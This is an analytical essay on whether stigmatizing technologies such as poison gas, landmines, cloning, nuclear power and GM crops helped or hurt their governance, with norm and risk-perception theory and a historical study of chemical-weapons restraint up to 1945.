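# When stigmatizing a technology helped or hurt its safe governance

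## What stigmatizing a technology means and how its effects can be judged

A technology is stigmatized when people consider the whole category disgraceful and shun it without weighing each case. Poison gas is stigmatized, as are anti-personnel landmines, human cloning, nuclear power and genetically modified crops in many countries, though the strength of the stigma and the reasons for it vary widely. Campaigners against a dangerous technology have often tried to make it shameful as well as illegal, hoping that shame would deter people where the law was weak. Whether people ended up safer is a separate question that evidence can partly answer.

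In ancient Greece, a stigma was a mark on a person that signified infamy. Kunreuther and Slovic (1999), in *Coping with Stigma*, describe the practice as a form of risk management because the mark warned others to keep away. They think stigma can still serve this purpose. A restaurant with lax safeguards against bacteria deserves its bad reputation, and its loss of customers may deter others. But the reaction to a hazard can also do far more damage than the hazard itself. Their leading example is British beef. After press reports in the autumn of 1995 that eating beef might cause a fatal brain disease, consumption in Britain fell 20% by Christmas and about 1.4 million households stopped buying it. Kunreuther and Slovic declined to call this an overreaction, because the science was still inconclusive when they wrote. Researchers have since accepted that infected beef caused the disease. It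 has killed nearly 180 people in Britain, well below the worst forecasts of the 1990s, but shoppers had to decide whether to buy beef years before anyone could know this.

*Technological Stigma* (Gregory, Flynn and Slovic, 1995) extends the idea of stigma from people to things. It defines technological stigma as the public identifying a product, place or technology as dangerous and avoiding it because of its association with health risks. Danger alone is not enough, since ladders and chainsaws are dangerous but not stigmatized. *The Affect Heuristic* (2001), a chapter on stigma and risk, adds that stigma marks something as tainted that was good or should have been. That fits food and power stations better than weapons, which are made to do harm. For weapons, the sociologist Erving Goffman's older definition of stigma, "an attribute that is deeply discrediting", works better. *The potential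 stigmatizing effect of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (Sauer and Reveraert, 2018) applies it to states that keep nuclear arms.

### Stigma, norms, taboos and laws

A norm is a shared expectation about what members of a group should do, whether or not a law states it. A taboo is a prohibition so strong that people treat breaking it as unthinkable. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, traces how a taboo developed against the first use of nuclear weapons. In the 1950s, several American leaders expected the bomb to become just another weapon. Later, battlefield uses that some of them had thought plausible became practically unthinkable. Tannenwald distinguishes the taboo, which is a belief about the behaviour, from the record of non-use, which deterrence or prudence could produce without a taboo. She therefore looks for evidence of the taboo in diplomatic statements,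 decision-makers' private moral concerns and changes in military policy.

Norms and taboos apply to conduct, while a stigma attaches to a thing and often to whoever holds it. The two often occur together, but not always. There is a taboo against using nuclear weapons, for example, yet the states that possess them still regard them as a source of status.

Stigma also differs from illegality, since many illegal acts carry no disgrace and a taboo can hold without a law. When Tannenwald wrote, no treaty explicitly prohibited the use of nuclear weapons, and the World Court had said in 1996 that it could not definitively conclude whether use would be unlawful when a state's survival was at stake. The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons now forbids use, but it binds only the states that join it, and none of them has nuclear weapons.

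Ordinary regulation works by degrees, with a regulator setting a dose, safety margin or licence condition and permitting whatever stays within it. Stigma has no such scale. *Coping with Stigma* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1997), a conference draft of a later article by the same authors, gives the example of the mineral-water company Perrier. Around 1990, dirty filters let a minute amount of benzene, a known carcinogen, into its water. The US Food and Drug Administration judged the health risk to be nil, but Perrier withdrew every bottle worldwide under consumer pressure. Within a year it had lost half its share of the American market for imported mineral water.

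Most of the early research on technological stigma dealt with fear that follows an accident or a discovery of pollution. After the reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the governor of Pennsylvania advised that pregnant women and young children might be wise to leave the area. Some 144,000 people left, 39% of those living within 15 miles, according to Slovic, Flynn and Gregory (1994), in *Stigma Happens*. Nobody had organised that reaction, whereas deliberate stigmatization is an organised effort to attach disgrace to a technology. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which activists founded in 2007 on the model of the landmine campaign, is a clear example. Sauer and Reveraert explain that advocates of the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons expected it to strengthen the norm against them and provoke a debate inside nuclear-armed democracies, but not to eliminate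 any weapons by itself. Tannenwald (2020) accordingly treats it as a stigmatization treaty more than a disarmament treaty. A participant in the campaign, writing for E-International Relations, argues that activists can discuss stigmatization openly without weakening it.

Some episodes fall in between. In 1989 the CBS programme *60 Minutes*, prompted by an environmental group, reported that Alar, a growth regulator that farmers used on apples, could cause cancer. Millions of people stopped buying all apples, whether or not they had been treated with Alar, and growers put their losses at more than $100 million. Kunreuther and Slovic suspect that CBS wanted only to push the Environmental Protection Agency to act on Alar and did not foresee that people would stop buying apples. Campaigners can choose a target and write exceptions into their demands, but the public may not keep to those limits.

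### Use, development and people

A stigma on using a technology does not necessarily affect its development. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five states to hold nuclear weapons pending disarmament and prepare to use them, so a strong taboo on first use has coexisted with large arsenals. If research itself is stigmatized, the technology may never be developed enough for anyone to use it, well or badly.

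The third possible target is the people involved. Most writers on nuclear arms speak of stigmatizing the weapons, which representatives of nuclear-armed states prefer. Sauer and Reveraert think this makes little sense, because the purpose is to change what governments do, and stigmatizing a missile does not shame the government that owns it. The obstacle to shaming governments is that possession still brings prestige. In 2015 Boris Johnson, then mayor of London, wrote that giving up Trident, Britain's submarine-launched nuclear missiles, would turn the country into "a kind of military capon".

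Stigma can also attach to people who did nothing to create the danger. After radioactive caesium chloride contaminated children in the Brazilian city of Goiânia, hotels elsewhere in Brazil turned away the city's residents, people stoned cars from the region, and airline pilots refused to fly with passengers from Goiânia on board. Slovic and colleagues cite the episode as strong evidence that places acquire stigmas. In a stigmatized field of research, the engineers and inspectors who could make the technology safer may likewise share its bad reputation.

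### The five cases

Chemical weapons have the longest history of the five. The 1925 Geneva Protocol outlawed their use in war, and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention extended the ban to making and keeping them. Archives from the decades between the two treaties give some evidence of whether leaders held back from using them out of revulsion, fear of retaliation or doubts about their military value.

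Anti-personnel landmines keep killing and maiming civilians long after a war ends. In the 1990s, a coalition of charities and middle-sized states campaigned against them. The campaign produced the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which the United States, Russia and China never joined.

Human cloning became a public issue in 1997, when scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult cell. Many governments then outlawed cloning babies, but the same laboratory technique can produce embryos for stem-cell research, so the stigma could spread to that research too.

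The stigma attached to nuclear power combines both kinds, since organised opposition drew on the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. When countries have closed reactors early, coal or gas has often supplied the replacement electricity.

Genetically modified crops, whose DNA scientists have altered in the laboratory, met organised resistance in Europe from the late 1990s. Farmers who do not plant them grow conventional varieties, in some cases with more insecticide.

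### Four tests

Four questions decide whether a stigma helped or hurt:

1. Did dangerous use or development fall, compared with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the stigma?
2. Did people's judgement of the risk become more accurate or less?
3. Was the substitute, meaning what people used or built instead, safer?
4. Did safety work, disclosure and inspection gain or suffer?

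The hardest part of judging the effects of stigma is estimating what would have happened without it, because nobody can observe that. In a dispute over the nuclear waste repository that the US government planned at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a critic argued that the project's bad image had done no harm, since the economy of nearby Las Vegas was growing. Slovic and colleagues replied that growth alone couldn't show this, because one has to estimate how the city would have fared without the project. The same reasoning applies to campaigners' successes, since an army that never used a weapon may not have wanted it. Opposition may also have changed a technology's design even where it didn't stop the technology. Bauer (1995), in *Resistance to New Technology*, argues from nuclear power, information technology and biotechnology that resistance gives a technology its particular shape.

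Kunreuther and Slovic's 1997 draft offers a monetary measure of how accurately people judge risk. Suppose a product would sell at price B if it carried no risk, but it injures a user with probability p, and an injury costs L. A risk-neutral buyer should then pay S = B − pL. If the market price V is lower than S, the gap S − V measures the stigma. To use invented figures, a product that would sell for $100 if it carried no risk, but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a $5,000 injury, should sell for $95. If it sells for $60, stigma accounts for $35 of the $40 difference.

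The measure is simple, but it requires an agreed value of p, which the most important disputes lack. In the 1970s, opponents of a liquefied-gas terminal at Oxnard, California, used maps of worst-case vapour-cloud explosions that gave no probabilities, and every resident could find their own house under a cloud on at least one map. The federal regulator put the chance of one scenario, with 130,000 deaths, at less than one in 10^50. The maps were misleading, but no engineer can know a probability that small either, because the chance of an error in the analysis must be vastly greater, so expert estimates are a fallible standard for judging public fear.

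Stigma can help or hinder safety work. Kunreuther and Slovic point out that after a reactor accident that released little radiation, the largest costs might come from public reaction and a long shutdown of the industry, perhaps tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. An operator who expects such losses has good reason to spend more on prevention, but fear of disgrace is also a reason to keep quiet about faults. Mandel (2005), writing about nuclear power and genetically modified products among others, argues that prolonged controversies prevent society from managing new technologies well.

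### An accounting rule

The comparison with substitutes belongs to a wider body of work on risk trade-offs, in which avoiding one danger creates another. Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, borrows the term "iatrogenic" from medicine, where it describes harm caused by treatment. He calls the danger a policy is meant to reduce the "target risk" and any danger it adds a "countervailing risk". For example, by 1997 passenger-side airbags in American cars had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Wiener advises maximising the difference between the risk removed and the risk added, rather than ignoring side effects or refusing to accept any.

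A simple inequality expresses that idea for stigma. For each unit of activity that people avoid, stigma lowers net harm if

h_T > r·h_S + (1 − r)·b

Here h_T is the harm from one unit of the target technology, r is the share of the avoided activity that a substitute replaces, h_S is the harm from one unit of the substitute, and b is the benefit lost on each unit that nothing replaces. All harms and benefits must be measured on the same scale, and the rule assumes that the substitute does the job equally well. The rule compares the target's harm with the substitute's harm if the substitute replaces all of the avoided activity (r = 1), and with the target's benefit if it replaces none (r = 0).

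Suppose that h_S is 5, r is 0.8 and b is 1. The right-hand side is then 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 1, or 4.2. For every unit avoided, shunning a technology makes matters worse by 2.2 if its harm is 2 but better by 5.8 if its harm is 10, even if public disgust is equally strong in both cases.

Harm from activity that continues under the stigma should be counted separately. If people avoid 100 units of the technology with a harm of 10, the gain is 580. But if another 1,000 units continue, and competent staff leave, making each unit more harmful by 0.6, the loss is 600, which is more than the gain. The comparison should also include milder remedies. Wiener's example is a "smart" airbag that would save more adults while killing fewer children. A safer design or a better inspection regime might likewise work better than either shunning a technology or leaving it alone.

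Critics of this style of analysis object that it favours whatever analysts can count and leaves out ethics. Borsuk, Felgenhauer and Wiener (2026) respond in *Risk-Risk Analysis and SRM*, which examines proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. They say that analysts should include political dangers that are hard to measure, and consider who bears each risk as well as how large it is. They add that the method does not require a single metric. The inequality above is cruder than the analysis they describe, because it adds up harms to different people regardless of who suffers them.

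The hardest term to get right is h_T, which has to include rare disasters as well as everyday damage. If the technology with a routine harm of 2 also has a one-in-100,000 chance per unit of a catastrophe with a harm of one million, its expected harm rises by 10, to 12, and avoiding it now looks clearly right. If the chance is one in a million, the total is only 3, below the threshold of 4.2. Experts often disagree tenfold about the probability of an event that has never happened, and here that is enough to reverse the verdict. The substitute may also carry a risk of catastrophe, which belongs in h_S.

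## Theories of how stigma restrains and how it misleads

Most theories of stigma rest on conformity, in which people take their view of a technology from others or keep quiet when they disagree. Political scientists have used this to explain why governments gave up certain weapons, and risk researchers to explain why the public feared apples treated with Alar. The two literatures share a term. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, took the phrase "norm cascade" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A year later, Sunstein and the economist Timur Kuran described how cascades can mislead whole societies.

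### From campaign to habit

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of an international norm into three stages. In the first, campaigners persuade some governments to adopt a new standard. For example, Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker, was so shaken by the battle of Solferino in 1859 that he helped found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to convince commanders that captured medical staff were neutral and not spoils of war. Campaigners often have to rename a practice before people will condemn it. Opponents of "female circumcision" had little success until they called it mutilation and campaigned against it as violence against women.

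The second stage starts at a tipping point, which norms rarely reach before about a third of all states have adopted them. It took from 1848 to 1930 for twenty states to give women the vote, but about 48 more did so in the next twenty years, even where no one at home was pressing for it. Some states' support matters more than others'. A ban on a weapon, for example, needs support from countries that make or use it. In the last stage, the norm becomes a habit and people stop debating it.

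Finnemore and Sikkink concede that nobody has explained why norms tip or how to predict when they will. The one-third figure comes largely from norms that succeeded, so a campaign that wins over a third of states can't count on the rest following. Many of the people who campaigned for suffrage and against slavery also campaigned against alcohol, but the norm against alcohol never tipped. Norms seem to spread best when they are clear and specific and protect innocent people from bodily harm with an obvious cause. A landmine that blows off a child's leg fits that description much better than a reactor that might slightly raise cancer rates.

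After the tipping point, governments that stay outside a treaty damage their reputations. A state that others regard as a rogue loses trust it needs for unrelated business, and its own citizens may think less of it. This should matter most to governments that are unsure of their standing. Finnemore and Sikkink cite research suggesting that Japan accepted international norms on refugees more readily than Germany because it was less secure about its role as a political leader. They also point out that the United States felt obliged to explain why it still needed landmines in South Korea, which it would not have done without a norm against them. But explaining the policy was much easier than changing it, and the United States kept the mines.

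Stigma can also restrain a technology by deterring the workers, banks and firms it depends on. Professions teach values as well as techniques, and if engineers come to see a line of work as disgraceful, employers will have to pay more for staff and may not get the best. Banks and firms with other customers may refuse the business to protect their reputations. This would probably slow a technology that depends on rare skills and private money. A government with its own laboratories and budget can continue far longer, as the nuclear powers did through decades of protest.

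### How the nuclear taboo arose

The best-documented example of deliberate stigmatization is the nuclear taboo, which Tannenwald traces to public pressure, rivalry between states, the scruples of individual leaders and the growing precedent of non-use. In 1945 the bomb carried no particular stigma, and about 86% of Americans surveyed approved of its use on Japan. It could have become a normal part of strategic bombing, or it could have become like poison gas, which armies had used in the First World War but mostly avoided in the Second.

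Tannenwald thinks the first step in stigmatizing a thing is to put it in a category of its own. President Truman helped do this to the atomic bomb by giving custody of it to a civilian commission instead of the armed forces. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" as a class that included atomic, radioactive, chemical and biological weapons. The Soviet Union repeatedly proposed a ban on using atomic weapons, which would have constrained the United States more because the Soviet Union had the larger conventional army. By Tannenwald's account, a petition that the communist-led World Peace Council launched in 1950 gathered 500 million signatures. From 1954, fallout from hydrogen bomb tests gave ordinary people a reason to worry about their own health, and a mass movement grew in North America, Western Europe and Japan.

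The Eisenhower administration tried to stop nuclear weapons from being stigmatized. From 1953 it wrote small nuclear weapons into military plans as though they were ordinary munitions, and Secretary of State John Foster Dulles campaigned against what he called a "false distinction". "Somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo", he told the National Security Council in October 1953. By 1957 he had concluded that world opinion was not ready for nuclear weapons in local wars, and that using them would make America look as ruthless as Germany had. Because Dulles did not share the taboo and was speaking in private, his conclusion is good evidence that stigma constrained people who disagreed with it.

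The nuclear case is weaker evidence that stigma decided the outcome. The political scientist Scott Sagan attributes non-use mainly to prudence, including fear of setting a precedent. Tannenwald replies that leaders described a moral obligation and not only a sensible rule. Both motives pointed the same way in most crises, so they are hard to separate in the record. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the two superpowers had strong reasons of their own to agree on limits. Tannenwald also allows for luck, since the taboo might never have developed if Eisenhower had been president before Truman. The taboo had time to become established because few countries could build a bomb.

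Concern for reputation does not restrain people who want to shock, and for terrorists a weapon's stigma may be part of its appeal. A bomb that scatters radioactive material may kill no more people than a large conventional one, but Tannenwald warns that it would have far more political effect because it would break a taboo.

### How stigma misleads

People judge danger by more than expected deaths. *Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987) traced public fear largely to dread and unfamiliarity. People dread hazards that they cannot control and that could kill many at once, and they are wary of hazards that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects. A small accident at a reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause more alarm than a train crash that kills dozens, because people take the small accident as a sign that nobody has the risk under control. That inference is reasonable for a new technology,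 because one accident is then strong evidence about the failure rate. An accident after decades of operation should count for much less.

People also judge a technology by how much they like or dislike it, a shortcut that psychologists call the affect heuristic. Those who dislike a technology tend to think its dangers are large and its benefits small, although many technologies have both large dangers and large benefits. Stigma can therefore bias estimates of both. Fear also leads people to focus on the worst case and ignore how likely it is, which Sunstein (2004), in *Fear and Liberty*, calls probability neglect.

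Society can amplify these individual errors. Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, describe how scientists, journalists, campaigners and friends pass on news of a hazard, each strengthening some parts of the message and dropping others. Heavy coverage, disputes between experts and dramatic images all increase alarm. The effects can then spread far beyond the original fault. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, French producers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers then fell by more than 25%. Public alarm can affect experts too. In 1984, amid public anxiety about food and water, the US Environmental Protection Agency concentrated on those two sources of exposure to the fumigant EDB, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source.

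Kasperson and colleagues deny that there is a "true" risk that society distorts. They have a point, because technical estimates often leave out who bears a danger and an accident's consequences beyond the immediate deaths, and public alarm can force analysts to include these. But they also list smoking, indoor radon and driving without a seat belt as serious dangers that the public of the 1980s took lightly, and nobody can judge that people worry too little about a danger without some standard independent of public feeling.

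*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) gives the fullest account of how a false belief can become widespread. People judge how likely a danger is by how easily they can recall an example, so frequent discussion makes it seem more likely, which leads to more discussion. Some people join in because they assume others know more, and some join in or keep their doubts to themselves to avoid disapproval.

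In a simple model, a consensus can form on very little evidence. Suppose a technology is in fact safe, and each person has private evidence that is right two times in three. They announce their opinions in turn, and each of the first two follows their own evidence. If both announce "dangerous", a third person whose evidence points to "safe" should still side with them, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position and does the same. The chance that the first two are both wrong is 1/3 × 1/3, or one in nine. If they are, a thousand people may agree that the technology is dangerous because of two mistakes, even though each person acted rationally.

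The same process carries a norm past its tipping point, and it spreads true and false beliefs equally well. Kuran and Sunstein accept that campaigns often do good by drawing attention to problems the public has ignored. They propose protecting regulators from sudden surges of opinion through peer review, cost-benefit analysis and a public database of scientific findings on risk.

Such remedies are hard to apply once a technology offends values that people refuse to trade. The psychologist Philip Tetlock has found that people condemn others merely for weighing a value they hold sacred against money. An official who asks what will replace a stigmatized technology may therefore look disloyal. But the question matters because reducing one risk can increase another, as John Graham and Jonathan Wiener documented in *Risk versus Risk* (1995). For example, Kasperson and colleagues report that after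 Three Mile Island, operators around the world shut down and restarted nuclear reactors more often for safety checks, although shutdown and restart are by far the riskiest phases of operation.

Sunstein (2003) concludes in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strong rule of precaution gives no guidance, because every course, including doing nothing, carries some risk. In *Precautions against What?* (2005), he adds that when such a rule seems to give an answer, it is often because one of the risks is easier to call to mind. Stigma has this effect because it makes the dangers of the targeted technology vivid and leaves those of its substitute in the background.

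Fear of stigma can also lead people to hide the facts. After Hiroshima, the US War Department and General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, played down radiation sickness, apparently because they feared the public would class the bomb with poison gas. In the 1950s the government suppressed information about fallout from its tests. Tannenwald recounts these episodes as part of the history of the taboo, but they are also examples of officials withholding information outsiders needed to judge the risk.

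Finally, stigma may drive out people who could have made a field safer. If the most conscientious leave first, those who remain will be less careful on average, which matters most when stigma shrinks the field without ending it.

### When a bright line is worth keeping

The economist Thomas Schelling gave a reason to think that indifference to costs and benefits can be wise, though Sunstein and other critics regard it as a mistake. In an appendix to *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling considered the argument that a small, accurate nuclear weapon is just another form of artillery. He accepted that the physical difference was disappearing but denied that this settled whether the two should be treated alike, because limits in war depend on what each side expects of the other.

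Schelling compares the limit on nuclear weapons to a border. The land a hundred miles either side of the Soviet-Iranian frontier is much the same, but the frontier is the one place where an army can stop and both sides will understand that it means to stop. An army that crosses it has no other obvious place to halt, so the enemy has to assume the worst. Schelling calls such a place a focal point. For nuclear weapons, the only limit that everyone can recognise is not using them at all, because they come in a continuous range of sizes and uses. A rule that allowed only small ones would have no obvious boundary, and an enemy could not be confident that it would hold.

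On this view, an analyst who counts only the casualties of a small nuclear strike has left out its largest cost, which is the damage to the line itself. An exception is worth making only if

g > q·C

where g is the gain from the exception, q is the probability that it destroys the line, and C is the loss if the line goes. To use invented figures, suppose a strike would save 1,000 lives but has a 1% chance of leading to wars that kill ten million. The expected loss is 100,000 lives, so the line should hold. If its collapse would cost only 10,000 lives, the expected loss is 100, and the exception is justified.

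So a bright line can pass a cost-benefit test if people apply the test once, to the rule, rather than to each case. Leaders in a crisis will be tempted to think their own exception is too small to matter. Because a large enough C can justify any rule, defenders of a ban may be tempted to overstate it, and they need to show that one breach would bring others.

The lost benefit was small in some of the nuclear cases. In 1978 President Carter shelved the neutron bomb, which would have killed with radiation while causing less blast and heat. The political scientist Stanley Hoffmann observed that it met the traditional requirements for a just weapon, but opponents feared that it would make nuclear war easier to contemplate. The United States also gave up using nuclear explosions for industrial work such as excavation, partly to avoid making them seem normal. It lost little by doing so, because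 doubts about their feasibility and environmental effects had already weakened the case for them.

Schelling's argument is strongest among rivals who watch each other and would answer a breach with one of their own. It is weak for consumer products and power stations, because buying an apple or keeping a reactor running does not release anyone else from a promise. Regulators can also set limits short of a ban. In those cases the critics are right that refusing to weigh trade-offs sacrifices benefits without protecting anything. Human cloning lies in between. Governments can ban the transfer of a cloned embryo to a womb, which is as clear a line as a ban on all cloning and leaves room for research.

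### Predictions for the five cases

If these theories are right, stigmatizing a broad category with many useful technologies should do more harm than stigmatizing a narrow one. Suppose avoiding one dangerous use of a technology prevents 50 units of harm, and losing each harmless use does two units of harm. Stigmatizing a category with nine harmless uses then brings a net gain of 32 units, but with 29 harmless uses it brings a net loss of eight. Chemical weapons and landmines are narrow categories, while cloning techniques, nuclear power and genetically modified crops all have uses that many people value. Campaigners may still prefer a broad target, because simple norms spread more easily than norms with exceptions.

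Stigma should restrain governments and firms most when they need the good opinion of others and have a reputation to lose. It should also have more effect on acts that outsiders can see. A gas attack leaves visible victims, but a cracked pipe or a failed trial may be known only to the people with the most reason to hide it. Stigma should therefore deter open use more reliably than it improves the reporting of faults.

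People are likely to misjudge risks most when the stigmatized technology is strange and dreaded and its substitute is familiar. Coal smoke and insecticides have been around for generations and do their damage without much drama, so people who reject nuclear reactors or modified crops may not notice the harm they are accepting instead.

Timing should matter too, because a stigma that takes hold before armies or industries depend on a technology meets less resistance. But such an early stigma also forms when people know least about the danger. Once it has become a habit, few people have reason to question it, and it may last for decades after engineers have made the technology safer.

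## Historical studies of chemical weapons

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, before any army had gas shells, delegates agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gases. Price and Tannenwald (1996), in *Norms and Deterrence*, explain that delegates accepted the ban largely because they did not expect it to matter. Price (1995), in *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, reports that the American delegation rejected the ban and that one of its members said others tended to "attach odium" to this position.

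The Hague declaration bound its signatories only in wars among themselves, and it covered shells but no other way of releasing gas. On 22 April 1915, German troops opened cylinders of chlorine near Ypres in Belgium. Germany argued that gas was no crueller than shellfire, and both sides used it until the war ended. Some restraint survived for a while. France at first forbade its gunners to fire phosgene, which is deadlier than chlorine, and allowed it only when the situation at Verdun became critical in February 1916. In 1919, the director of the French chemical service wrote that he had held such shells back until Germany broke the letter of the declaration. That may be true, but by then he had good reason to present France as the reluctant party.

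### How gas came to be singled out

The political scientist Richard Price argues that nothing about gas itself made the taboo on chemical weapons inevitable. He studies the taboo through genealogy, a method he takes from Nietzsche and Foucault. A genealogist assumes that the reasons people now give for a moral rule may have little to do with how it arose, and looks for the accidents and power struggles behind it. Price uses conference records, legislative debates and newspapers to trace when people began to treat gas as a separate category of weapon, how they justified this, and which counter-arguments later became impossible to make in public.

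The chemical industry and the armies' own gas services accidentally helped stigmatize chemical weapons. After the First World War, American and British chemical firms wanted tariffs and the gas services wanted to avoid being disbanded, so both exaggerated what the next gas war would be like. In March 1921 the *New York Times*, relying on reports from the US Chemical Warfare Service, told readers that three drops of a new poison would kill anyone they touched. Opponents of gas were making similar claims, so nobody contradicted the lobbyists until the public wanted gas banned. The lobbyists then reversed their position, and in 1926 the president of the American Chemical Society blamed the feeling against gas on hysteria and propaganda.

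At a naval conference in Washington in 1921 and 1922, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon and forbidding its use only against cities. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed a complete ban instead. Delegates agreed, partly because the ban seemed only to repeat the Hague declaration and partly because it did not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. The Washington treaty never came into force, but diplomats reused its clause on gas in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. Most countries that joined the protocol reserved the right to retaliate, so in effect the protocol banned only first use.

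Price and Tannenwald think governments would probably not have agreed on a ban in the 1920s without the Hague precedent. This is hard to test, because the gassing of hundreds of thousands of veterans might have led to a ban anyway, and there was already an old aversion to poison. The Hague conference also forbade poisoned weapons, with no real debate. Price has stronger evidence about how people judged the risk. The taboo grew out of claims that were false when people made them, and by 1927 the *New York Times* was dismissing them as "sheer romancing". Price has since written that the fear of aircraft gassing cities was still legitimate. So the stigma may have led to a useful rule while making people's understanding of the danger less accurate.

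In the last part of his account, on power, Price places the Hague declaration among the rules European states used to mark themselves off as civilised. Violators have used the same distinction to excuse themselves. When Italy gassed Ethiopians in 1935 and 1936, Italians contended that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. In 1988 the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, defended his country's use of gas against Iran by telling Western critics, "You are living on a civilized continent."

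### Why armies held back in the Second World War

After Italy used gas in Ethiopia, many people expected it to be used routinely in the next war. Japan used gas in China, but no army used it on a large scale on the battlefields of Europe. Away from the battlefield, the German authorities murdered millions of people, most of them Jews, in gas chambers. Historians usually attribute the absence of large-scale gas warfare in Europe to fear of retaliation, revulsion backed by law, and armies' lack of preparation, though another explanation is that gas was not worth using.

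Fear of retaliation is much of the reason armies in Europe did not wage gas warfare in the Second World War. Germany had developed tabun, the first nerve agent, which the Allies lacked, but an adviser from the chemical industry told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies could probably make it too. Churchill had publicly promised in 1942 to answer any gas attack on the Soviet Union with gas attacks on German cities. Explanations based on revulsion or on respect among civilised nations fit the eastern front poorly. The German leadership considered its Soviet enemies subhuman and broke almost every other law of war there, yet it did not adopt gas as a weapon of the campaign.

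British records show that some leaders gave morality little weight. In June 1940, when the head of the British army proposed spraying mustard gas on invading troops, a Major-General Henderson objected that some people would wonder whether it mattered which side won. Churchill supported the plan anyway. In July 1944 he demanded a cold-blooded calculation of whether using gas would benefit Britain and called it absurd to consider morality. The chiefs of staff advised against it for practical reasons. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* quotes the historian Ulf Schmidt, who thinks scholars have given the Allies too much credit for foresight and moral leadership, because the Allies came very close to launching a full-scale chemical attack.

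Price and Tannenwald accept that fear of retaliation mattered but ask why gas inspired a fear that firebombing did not. They also think stigma explains why armies were unprepared to use gas. Law and public opinion kept it from becoming a standard weapon in the 1920s and 1930s, so commanders who considered it later had too little gas and too little training. A German history of gas warfare written for the US Army partly supports this, listing legal restraints as one reason gas had a low priority in Germany.

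The political scientist Jeffrey Legro attributes the unpreparedness to the culture of military organisations, though he allows that the prohibition had some influence. The British biochemist J. B. S. Haldane made a similar point in 1925, when he complained that the army had stopped training every soldier in gas defence a few years earlier. He suspected that officers disliked the science involved and that putting on a respirator did not look smart on drill. Neither explanation applies to the end of the war, when the United States had plenty of gas.

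Poor military value doesn't explain the restraint either. Military staffs repeatedly judged gas useful in particular situations, even though it was unreliable in wind and weak against troops with good masks. General Omar Bradley, who commanded American ground forces on D-Day, later wrote that even a little persistent gas on Omaha Beach might have made his men lose their foothold. Price and Tannenwald think gas would have been enormously effective against Japanese soldiers in the caves and tunnels of the Pacific islands.

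They also describe the Pacific as a case with no threat of retaliation, which is a slight overstatement. Until Germany surrendered in May 1945, using gas against Japan might have started a gas war in Europe, and Japan could still have gassed Chinese troops and civilians. But in the last three months of the war, the United States would have been expected to use gas under the usual explanations. It had the stocks, a suitable target, and an enemy that could do little in return. American propaganda had also portrayed the Japanese as savages, which Price himself says made gas more acceptable to the public.

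### General Marshall's proposal

On 29 May 1945 the US Army chief of staff, General George Marshall, suggested using gas against the last pockets of Japanese resistance on outlying islands. The army was then fighting on Okinawa, where about 12,000 Americans died. Marshall's idea was to saturate an area, possibly with mustard gas, and wait until the defenders were too sick to fight. He thought gas was no less humane than the phosphorus and flamethrowers his troops were already using, and he wanted to keep it away from civilians. He recognised that public opinion would be a problem but believed the government could deal with it.

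This is a hard case for the theory that a taboo makes an act unthinkable, because Marshall was not reckless and he considered using chemical weapons in some detail. *Unthinkable and Tragic* (Dolan 2013) uses psychological research on trade-offs to explain how that could happen. A taboo may stop constraining an individual when it conflicts with another duty, rather than with money or convenience. A general who also has a duty to preserve his soldiers' lives can consider breaking the taboo without feeling that he has betrayed his principles.

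The United States did not use gas against Japan. President Roosevelt, who firmly opposed it, had publicly promised in 1943 never to use it first. He died in April 1945, but Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief military adviser, thought the promise still stood. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* (2024) reports that many soldiers also opposed using gas first. In a 1944 survey of enlisted men in Hawaii, 67% favoured using it only in retaliation and 24% favoured using it first. Japan surrendered in August 1945, so nobody knows what President Truman would have decided before an invasion.

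The episode suggests that the stigma worked more through other people's commitments than through Marshall's own conscience. Roosevelt's promise turned his revulsion into a policy that outlived him and that someone would have had to reverse in public. This is closer to Schelling's bright line than to a strict taboo. It also fits Price and Tannenwald's argument about preparation, since the most important effects of a stigma may come years before a crisis.

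Archives are a poor guide to the effects of a taboo. Officials leave no record of options they find unthinkable or options nobody wants, so a lack of documents is consistent with both a strong taboo and simple indifference. Proposals such as Marshall's do leave a record, so the surviving documents overrepresent the moments when the taboo was weak. Officials also choose arguments that suit their position. Staff officers tend to give practical reasons because moral ones sound unprofessional, while presidents speaking in public have an incentive to give moral ones. The most informative documents are those in which someone complains about a restraint. For example, Churchill's attack on moral objections to gas shows that he thought some of his colleagues held them.

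Archives can show that a person raised a moral objection and whether anyone answered it, but not how much the objection influenced a decision that fear of retaliation would have produced anyway. By 1944, that fear alone was probably enough to explain restraint in Europe. The argument that stigma mattered rests mainly on the Pacific, where the decisive period lasted three months, and on the years before the war.

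### Whether gas was more humane than shells

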